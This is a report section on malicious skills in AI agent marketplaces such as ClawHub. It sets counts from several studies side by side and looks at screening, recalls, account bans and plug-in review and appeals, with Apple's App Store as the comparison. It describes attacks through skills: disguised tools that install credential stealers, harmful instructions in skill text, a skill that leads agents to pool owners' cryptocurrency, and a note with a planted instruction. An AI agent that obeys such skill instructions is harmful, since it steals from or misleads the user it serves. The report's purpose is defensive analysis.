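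The security company Koi published one of the first counts. In Koi (2026), researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent describe auditing all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign, which they called ClawHavoc. Its skills were disguised as useful tools, such as video downloaders or cryptocurrency wallet trackers, and came with instructions to install an extra program first. On Macs, that program stole passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, including some disguised as security scanners, among more than 10,700.

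Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk studied the same registry at almost the same time and confirmed only 76 malicious skills out of 3,984. Their software found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4 per cent, but they didn't have time to check every flagged skill by hand. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published.

Researchers at universities examined much larger collections. For Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the starting point was 98,380 skills that they collected in January 2026 from two websites that index public code on GitHub. They narrowed these down in three steps:

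1. Software searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, with a language model helping to judge the prose. It flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container holding fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. In 762 cases, the software recorded something suspicious, such as an attempt to send the fake passwords elsewhere.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

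One developer made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each impersonating a different brand. Of the individual problems across all 157 skills, 84 per cent were in the main text file and less than 9 per cent were in scripts, so a scanner that read only code would have missed most of these problems.

The researchers regard 157 as a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. They rechecked 413 of the skills they had flagged but not confirmed, and found that about 2 per cent were attacks they had missed. If that sample was typical, there were roughly 80 more. Another 93 per cent contained functions that the test hadn't triggered, and nobody knows how many of those were harmful.

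A second large scan, described in Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, covered 134,934 skills on Lobehub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. Running a container for each skill is expensive, so the team used a small language model to pick out the five passages in each skill most likely to influence an agent. A stronger model then judged those passages, at a total cost of about $34. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills:

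| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, posing as something harmless | 82 |
| Openly malicious | 49 |
| Tools for security testing, which can be used for attacks | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Reviewers couldn't agree | 121 |

The hidden group matters most, because users could install those skills by mistake. One claimed to back up passwords securely but uploaded the user's private keys. The many disputed cases also matter. The team reports that 83 per cent of its flags were correct, but that figure leaves out the disputed skills and the security tools. If every disputed skill were harmless, only 36 per cent of the 359 would be malicious.

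The method also missed 10 of the 21 attacks planted in a laboratory test, so the count of 131 malicious skills is probably too low. The team mostly left attacks in separate script files to other researchers.

### "Over 800, about a fifth"

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a much higher figure. In *SKILLLITE*, a paper on detecting malicious skills with small models, they write that the ClawHavoc campaign planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. They cite the network equipment company Cisco (2026), which had made the same claim that March in a blog post announcing a security product, but gave no source.

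The likely origin is Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks* (2026). The security company's first scans found almost 900 malicious skills among the about 5,000 packages then on ClawHub, or nearly 20 per cent. A later scan found more than 800. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reports that around 17 per cent of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February were malicious.

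Cisco's version differs from Bitdefender's, which attributed just over 300 skills to ClawHavoc and described three other kinds of attack. Cisco may have combined Bitdefender's percentage with Koi's count of 824, which was also "over 800" but came from a registry that had grown to more than twice the size. Koi's 824 skills were about 8 per cent of that registry.

The claim that a fifth of ClawHub was malicious is based on one company's automatic scans over a few weeks in early 2026. Bitdefender's researchers looked closely at only about 400 of the packages. The figure may have been roughly right at the time, but it isn't a reliable estimate for ClawHub today or for skills in general.

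### Why the rates differ

| Source | Where and when | Skills | Malicious | Share | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, early February 2026 | about 5,000 | almost 900 | nearly 20% | Software; people studied about 400 closely |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | A researcher checked each one |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | 8% | Not described |
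| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | People checked some of the flagged skills |
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Test runs, then two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces, 2026 | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Two reviewers |

The highest rate in the table is about 200 times the lowest, partly because the registries differ in kind. ClawHub was new and popular, many of its users owned cryptocurrency, and anyone with a GitHub account could publish there. The indexes that Liu and colleagues studied collected skills from all over GitHub, including many that nobody was trying to promote.

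Checking matters at least as much. Koi and Snyk looked at nearly the same skills in the same week, yet Koi's count was more than four times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from copies, since a researcher who recognises a campaign can quickly confirm 335 nearly identical skills, whereas Snyk's team stopped before finishing its list. Snyk's scan found a critical problem in 13.4 per cent of skills, close to Koi's 12 per cent, although a critical problem doesn't prove that a developer meant harm.

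The studies also differ in what they count as malicious. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if they had seen it do something harmful and judged the behavior deliberate. Etteib and colleagues put security-testing tools in a separate group, though a stricter reviewer might have called some of them malicious.

The registries changed quickly, so the date of each measurement matters. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 on ClawHub, or 0.16 per cent, compared with Koi's 8 per cent in mid-February. Even if their method had missed half of the malicious skills, the rate would still be far lower than Koi's. Some of the fall is probably real, since ClawHub had grown and had dealt with the first campaigns by then, but the two teams used such different methods that the size of the real fall can't be determined.

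All of these rates count listings rather than victims. A hundred copies of a fake wallet tracker might have had ten users in total or ten thousand. Download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people were affected, because attackers can inflate them. Popular skills may be safer than average. Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, and none of the 2,512 skills that Etteib and colleagues collected there were flagged for review.

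### What ClawHub did next

After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these tools flag as malicious. It removed the skills from the first campaigns or marked them as malicious.

Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May, after the new screening had started. It found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked:

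- Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs. They used almost the same trick as the 300 or so skills in ClawHavoc, yet in mid-May one had passed the automatic audit and the other had no verdict.
- One contained a file too large for many scanners to read. Another security company had publicly reported this skill in March, but it was still available in May.
- One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation.
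- One got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator profit at other buyers' expense.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The screening clearly has gaps, but these five skills don't show how well it works overall, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many bad ones the scanners stopped.

Two of the failures look fairly easy to fix. A registry can compare each new skill with those it has already removed, which should catch close copies of an old campaign. It can also hold any skill that a scanner couldn't read in full, as OpenAI already does when a check of tool definitions is unfinished. The two financial skills are harder to catch because they contained no malware in the usual sense, so a reviewer had to understand how the publisher made money.

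On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. NVIDIA's analysis tool now runs on all of them, and NVIDIA also documents what each one does. Unit 42 doesn't name the tool, so it may not be SkillSpector, NVIDIA's published skill scanner. In a test by Etteib and colleagues, SkillSpector caught 13 of 65 malicious skills and Cisco's scanner caught 10. The team's own method caught 62, but the test was biased in its favor because it used skills that the team's own scans had flagged.

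More scanning would at least be practical. Ou and colleagues' system uses small models that a company can run on its own computers. It took about 19 seconds per skill when tested on Liu and colleagues' 157 cases and some harmless ones. At that speed, one computer could check all 30,000 or so ClawHub skills in about a week. The larger GitHub indexes would take much longer. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found nearly 13 times as many skills as before, which would be about 1.2 million.

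### Recalling a plug-in

If OpenAI discovers that Acme's server has been passing users' searches to an advertising company, it can stop ChatGPT from connecting to the server, which disables Acme Notes for every ChatGPT user at once. OpenAI can't recover the searches Acme has already sent, but no new ones will follow. This is one of the few ways in which a remote plug-in is easier to control than a phone app.

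Skills are much harder to recall. When someone installs one, the agent usually copies its files to the user's computer. If ClawHub then deletes the listing, new users can't install the skill from there, but the installed copies keep working.

Removing a skill from an index may not delete its code either. All 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported have disappeared from the two indexes, but those sites mostly point to code stored on GitHub, which somebody else can list again.

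| Product | What the store or assistant can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Stop new downloads; on Android, warn users or block the app | Data the app has already sent |
| Custom GPT | Switch it off for everyone | Data already sent to outside services |
| Remote MCP server | Stop the assistant from connecting | Data on the developer's server, and access through other assistants |
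| Skill on the user's computer | Remove the listing | Installed copies, anything they have installed, and copies elsewhere |

Deleting the skill may not be enough. Some early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user removed the skill, according to Unit 42. Others had already stolen passwords. A useful recall notice would therefore have to tell people to look for leftover programs and change their passwords, and the registry would need to know who had installed the skill.

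Several companies now offer something closer to Play Protect. Koi's free tool, Clawdex, uses a list of malicious skills to check those on a user's machine, including any installed before Koi identified them as malicious. Cisco's DefenseClaw can block an installed skill by revoking its permissions and quarantining its files. It can also cut off an MCP server. Cisco says both actions take less than two seconds.

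These tools help only people who have installed them, which probably leaves out the least careful users. Play Protect, by contrast, comes with the phone. Agent developers could build in the same protection by having the agent check each skill against a list of recalled ones before loading it. The agent would also need to recognise slightly altered copies, since attackers often republish a skill under a new name.

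The stores would also have to share what they find. In Epic v. Apple, the two security experts disagreed about whether several stores would catch more malware than one. James Mickens argued that more people would be looking, while Aviel Rubin argued that each store would learn less. The court found both effects plausible but had no evidence on which was larger. The same skill package can appear in many registries, so a warning shared in only one leaves users of the others exposed. Snyk's researchers found that ClawHub still carried skills matching patterns other teams had already reported.

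### What a ban costs

Bans look promising at first because a few accounts cause most of the harm. Bitdefender traced the malicious skills it studied to 14 accounts. One had uploaded 354 of them, so closing it would have quickly removed a large part of the problem.

But a new account costs almost nothing where a registry asks only for a GitHub login. A ban deters an attacker only if starting again costs more than the attacker expects to earn before the next ban. Suppose a malicious skill brings in $50 a day. If a new account costs $99, as Apple's developer programme does, the attacker loses money if the store removes the skill within a day and roughly breaks even after two. If the account is free, the attacker profits however quickly the store acts, ignoring the work involved.

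That work can be very small. One account was submitting a new malicious skill every few minutes, apparently with a script. A modest fee won't deter attackers who are prepared to spend money. According to Koi, the Mac malware that ClawHavoc used rents for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Identity checks make it even harder for a banned developer to return, since they have to find another person or company whose identity they can use. The checks don't help much against stolen accounts. Bitdefender believes attackers had taken over several legitimate GitHub accounts, including one opened in 2016 that published both clean and malicious skills. If a store bans such an account, it punishes the victim, and the attacker moves on to another account. Requiring a fresh login and a second proof of identity before each publication would be more useful.

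A store can also make each account less useful for abuse by limiting how much it can submit. Under Anthropic's limit of ten plugin submissions a day, the account with 354 packages would have needed 36 days to upload them all, and somebody would probably have noticed before it finished.

Stores can also ban what attackers reuse. The 85 skills by one developer in Liu and colleagues' study had 26 lines of text in common, so a simple text comparison would have linked them even under different account names. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, supposedly by unrelated authors, that relied on the same attackers' web addresses. Attackers can change these things too, but rewriting 300 skills takes more effort than opening an account. The Mac skills that Unit 42 found in May used a new server and new malware but kept the old wording.

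Google is trying a compromise for Android apps distributed outside its store. Students and hobbyists won't need full identity verification, but they can install their apps on only a limited number of devices. A skill registry could likewise let anyone publish but cap installations until the publisher has proved who they are. This would work only if the agent enforced the cap, because users could otherwise copy the files straight from GitHub.

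## Review staff, delays, appeals and outside checks

Many of the remedies described so far require a person to check something, such as a doubtful test conversation or a skill that a scanner couldn't fully read. Apple was already short of reviewers' time when the App Store was a year old. A store for AI plug-ins needs more time per product, because somebody has to try a conversation with each one.

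### Minutes per app

Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 175,000 a week. The court in Epic v. Apple put the number of human reviewers at 500 in 2021. With the same staff, each reviewer would have handled about 350 submissions a week, or one every seven minutes in a 40-hour week without breaks or meetings.

Apple's EU filings give newer staff numbers. Apple reported 596 content moderators in mid-2025, and PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* gives a figure of 687 for 30 June 2026. Neither figure is a count of app reviewers. Both may leave out people who only review apps before publication, because Apple doesn't class that work as content moderation. The 687 also includes staff who check advertisements or handle intellectual property disputes.

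Submissions have grown much faster than this headcount. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, more than twice the 2025 rate (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). The site links the increase to apps made with AI.

The table compares these workloads with two earlier ones. The 2009 figures come from Fortune's *40 staffers. 2 reviews. 8,500 iPhone apps per week* (2009). 9to5Mac (2019), citing CNBC, reported that reviewers had to get through 50 to 100 apps a day while software tracked their speed.

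| Period | Staff | Reviews per person per week | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40, with two reviewing each app | 425 | 6 |
| 2019 | 300 | 250 to 500 | 5 to 10 |
| 2025 | 500, the figure from the 2021 ruling | 350 | 7 |
| Late July to October 2026 | 687, the wider count | 550 | 4 |

To keep averaging seven minutes per submission at the 2026 volume, Apple would need about 1,100 reviewers. But the time spent on any one review can differ greatly from the average. If four out of five submissions are small updates that take two minutes each, a reviewer has about 14 minutes for the fifth, even at the 2026 pace.

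### Who should wait

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that reviews took 1.5 days on average and 14 hours for minor updates. Several anonymous game studios reported waits of up to several weeks. One had five apps waiting on Apple for more than a week, although Google had approved all of them within 24 hours.

Both accounts can be true. If nine out of ten submissions took 12 hours, the tenth would have to take ten and a half days for the average to be 1.5 days. The delays seem to fall on new apps, since a studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change. Apple confirmed that it was prioritizing updates and using more automation. Google's review times had stayed much the same, probably in part because its human reviewers see only the submissions that software flags.

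In *The App Store review process needs fixing* (2026), Friedman argues that Apple has its priorities wrong, because reviewing bug fixes from developers with long clean records takes time away from catching fake password managers. In 2020 Apple promised to stop delaying bug fixes over guideline breaches, except on legal matters, but Friedman doubts that it has kept the promise. He proposes a programme for trusted developers, according to Tsai's *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (2026).

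Such a programme would free a lot of time, but it would make a trusted account much more valuable to a thief. Attackers on ClawHub apparently took over established GitHub accounts for this reason. A store could skip the human check for trusted developers only when an update changes little, and restore it when the app asks for new permissions or the company is sold.

### An hour for eight requests

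No AI store in this report has published how long a plug-in review takes, but we can roughly estimate it for Acme Notes. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to enter a trial request, wait for the answer, see which tool the model called and compare the result with the one Acme expected. The eight requests take 16 minutes. They have to work in every version of ChatGPT and Codex that will offer the plug-in, so testing three versions takes 48 minutes. Signing in, reading the tool definitions and comparing the responses with the privacy policy might take another 12 minutes, for a total of one hour.

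If each review took an hour, a reviewer could handle 40 plug-ins a week. A directory that received 1,000 submissions a week would need 25 reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford. At Apple's 2025 volume, the directory would need almost 4,400 reviewers.

Software can enter the requests and record the results, so the reviewer only has to read them. If that took half a minute per result, the whole review would take 24 minutes. But that covers only one attempt at each request. The 299 trials needed to put a 1 per cent bound on the failure rate would take a person ten hours at two minutes each, so people can't do testing on that scale by hand.

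### Waiting for OpenAI

Developers of ChatGPT apps, the forerunners of today's plug-ins, complained about long waits in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*. One had waited almost two months for approval of a small interface fix. Another waited about two and a half months for a first review, was rejected, then won on appeal. A third hesitated to start on small improvements if approval was "going to take another 90 days". People with quick approvals had little reason to join the thread, so these are probably among the worst cases.

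The reviewing itself may not have caused most of the delay. One developer saw from the app's usage records that somebody had tested it weeks before the decision arrived. Customer service told another developer that an app had passed OpenAI's internal checks, but it was still listed as "in review" more than a month later.

An OpenAI team member's explanation fits these accounts. He said the company had been rebuilding its systems to handle the number of submissions and had deliberately slowed publication to reduce the risk of faults. He apologised for not telling developers and asked them to report any wait of more than a week. A later post in the thread complained of a three-month wait.

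Under OpenAI's continuous review, software now approves most tool changes. OpenAI hasn't said that the delays were the reason, but the team member had asked whether the developers' fixes involved tool descriptions or the format of inputs and outputs, which are exactly what the software now checks.

A new version of a skill or listing has to go through the full review. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long this takes and refuses all requests to speed it up, whereas Apple lets developers ask for a faster review in an emergency. OpenAI's policy prevents well-connected developers from jumping the queue, but it also prevents Acme from quickly correcting a dangerous instruction in its skill. OpenAI should at least make an exception for security fixes.

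### Wrong rejections

The court in Epic v. Apple noted developers' complaints that Apple's guidelines were unclear and that reviewers applied them inconsistently. It partly blamed the number of apps each reviewer had to handle and found that Apple had been slow to hire more people or adopt automated tools.

Developers still make similar complaints. One studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had overlooked its test accounts and flagged its games as copies because they used common game mechanics. In *2 Months of Identical Copy-Paste Rejections for a Game Emulator*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of the app RPGPlayer says that Apple kept rejecting it for doing what approved apps already did. The developer adds that two appeals had brought no meaningful response and that users had been waiting more than 50 days for an important fix. These are the developers' own accounts, and Apple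 may have had reasons they don't mention.

Plug-in reviewers can also reject a good product by chance. Suppose a plug-in handles 95 per cent of requests correctly, and the store considers that good enough. If the reviewer runs eight trial requests once each, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will fail (1 − 0.95⁸). A store that rejected plug-ins for a single failure would therefore turn away about a third of the plug-ins it meant to accept. If it ran each request three times and rejected only those that failed the same request at least twice, it would turn away about 6 per cent. A single leak of somebody else's notes should still be enough to reject a plug-in.

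Chance failures are also hard to appeal, because the developer may never see the same failure again. Reviewers should therefore send the full test conversation with the rejection. OpenAI says it tells developers which checks failed, but a developer in the forum thread received rejections without explanation.

### What appeals can show

Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps. Apple says the number restored is low because most appealed removals involve fraud or illegality. The EU figures below come from the PPC Land article and from Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which covers complaints by businesses.

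| What the complaint was about | Period | Complaints | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App removals, worldwide | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Closed developer accounts, worldwide | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Removed or less visible content, EU | January to June 2026 | 828 | 268, including 32 in part | 32% |
| Suspended or closed accounts of all kinds, EU | January to June 2026 | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |
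| Removals and account closures, EU business complaints | July 2020 to July 2025 | 211 | 22 | 10% |

Apple reverses one decision in three or one in sixty, depending on the row of the table. The EU content figure may include complaints from users whose reviews Apple deleted, which would make it a poor guide to decisions about apps.

None of these percentages is an error rate. The developers who appeal aren't a random sample, since fraudsters lose nothing by appealing and honest hobbyists may give up. Apple also judges the appeals itself, so it can repeat a misreading of a rule on appeal. A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong, either. In the latest year of business complaints, Apple reversed five decisions, three of them after the developer had supplied information to address a violation.

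The worldwide figures also leave out appeals against rejections, the most common decision. Apple rejected almost 2.1 million submissions in 2025, but its report gives appeal figures only for removals and account closures.

A store could measure its accuracy more directly by having a second team review a random sample of decided submissions without knowing the first team's verdicts. Specialists would settle disagreements. The second team would need to see what the first one saw, so for plug-ins the store would have to keep the test conversations.

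Someone can also cause a wrongful removal by planting the offending content themselves. In August 2026 Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram after someone planted illegal content there and reported it anonymously, according to PPC Land. A competitor could do the same to Acme by sharing a note with a planted instruction and then reporting Acme Notes as dangerous. OpenAI allows appeals against removals, but it reserves the right to remove any plug-in "for any reason without notice". It needs to act quickly against a real attack, but for an established plug-in it could cut off the connection first and hear from the developer within a day or two, before making the removal permanent.

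### Reviewing a rival

Apple reviews apps that compete with its own, and appeals can reach a board of its senior leaders. In Epic v. Apple, Epic argued that Apple abused this position. Its main witness on this was Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, who said the company had used review as a weapon against competitors. He said Apple rejected Google Voice, a calling service, on a pretext, and that it feared the iPhone would turn into a Google phone. Epic also pointed out that Apple allowed its own game service, Apple Arcade, although it banned stores within the App Store.

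The court considered this evidence weak. Apple Arcade apparently followed the rule that users must download each game separately. Shoemaker had acknowledged that Google Voice was the first app of its kind and that Apple hadn't known how to respond. Beyond his testimony, the court found little objective evidence of favoritism. That finding covers only what Epic presented at one trial, and favoritism is hard to prove from outside because a rejected rival can't see how Apple treated similar apps.

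Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has not proved that Apple and Google discriminate in review against apps that compete with their own, but it has tried to prevent this through commitments that forbid it. The commitments, described in *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), also cover how the two companies rank apps and use developers' data.

Many plug-ins compete with something OpenAI offers, because ChatGPT can already search the web, write code and work with files. OpenAI could delay a rival's plug-in, and the developer couldn't tell this from an ordinary queue because OpenAI gives no review times. OpenAI also decides which plug-ins the directory promotes and which ones ChatGPT suggests, and developers can't apply for either.

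The model adds a form of ranking that phone stores don't have. If a user asks for a summary of some notes, ChatGPT chooses between Acme's tool and its own function. OpenAI bans plug-ins from steering this choice towards themselves, but the rule doesn't bind OpenAI. An outside tester could check for bias by giving the model two equally good tools, one labelled as OpenAI's, and then swapping the labels to see whether the choice follows the OpenAI label.

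### Who checks the store

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the most extensive outside checks on Apple. Apple must publish moderation figures twice a year in a standard format, handle complaints and undergo a yearly independent audit. Apple's *European Digital Services Act (DSA)* links to the audit reports. The auditors examine whether the App Store meets its duties under the act, not whether reviewers judged particular apps correctly.

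The figures include a download count for removed apps, which Apple leaves out of its worldwide report. Apps it removed in the first half of 2026 had 259.8 million downloads, although some may only have been outdated. But Apple declines to publish error rates for its automated tools because, it says, people make the final decisions. That is a poor reason when the tools monitor published apps, because a person looks only at what the software flags or somebody reports.

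Developers can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the act, but almost nobody does. Apple reported one such case in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Some certified bodies would not take an app store dispute. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services it covers, all social media or video platforms.

The business complaints in the table come under a separate EU regulation on fairness between platforms and the companies that use them. Apple settled these complaints in about four days on average in the latest year, but received only 48. Most developers who appeal evidently use other routes.

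In Britain, Apple's and Google's commitments to the CMA should produce the most useful figures for comparing stores. According to Wellway's *CMA Moves to Secure Fairer App Store Rules for UK Businesses*, the figures include the shares of submissions approved, rejected and appealed, review times, and the outcome of complaints. Apple's *DMCCA commitments* set January to June 2026 as the first period for public reports. But the companies compile the figures themselves, and PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* quotes the CMA as saying that the commitments "merely codify review processes that already exist". The British government's voluntary code of practice also asks app stores to vet apps for security and privacy and to give developers clear feedback on rejections.

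The British commitments bind only Apple and Google. Whether the EU rules apply to a service depends on how the law classifies it. The audit requirement also depends on size, starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A public directory of other companies' plug-ins looks much like an app store for these purposes, but regulators or courts would have to decide whether it counts as one. An AI store could publish the same figures voluntarily, but OpenAI's review requirements for developers contain none of them.

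All these checks examine the store's conduct, but an independent laboratory could examine the part of a plug-in that the store never sees. Acme might refuse to show its server code to OpenAI, a possible competitor, but agree to show it to a security firm under a confidentiality agreement. Google has for years required some outside services that read people's Gmail to pass a security assessment by an approved laboratory.

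A laboratory's certificate would be out of date as soon as Acme changed the code, though remote attestation could show whether the server was still running the version the laboratory examined. Because Acme would be paying the laboratory, the store would need to choose the laboratory itself or at least recheck some of its work.
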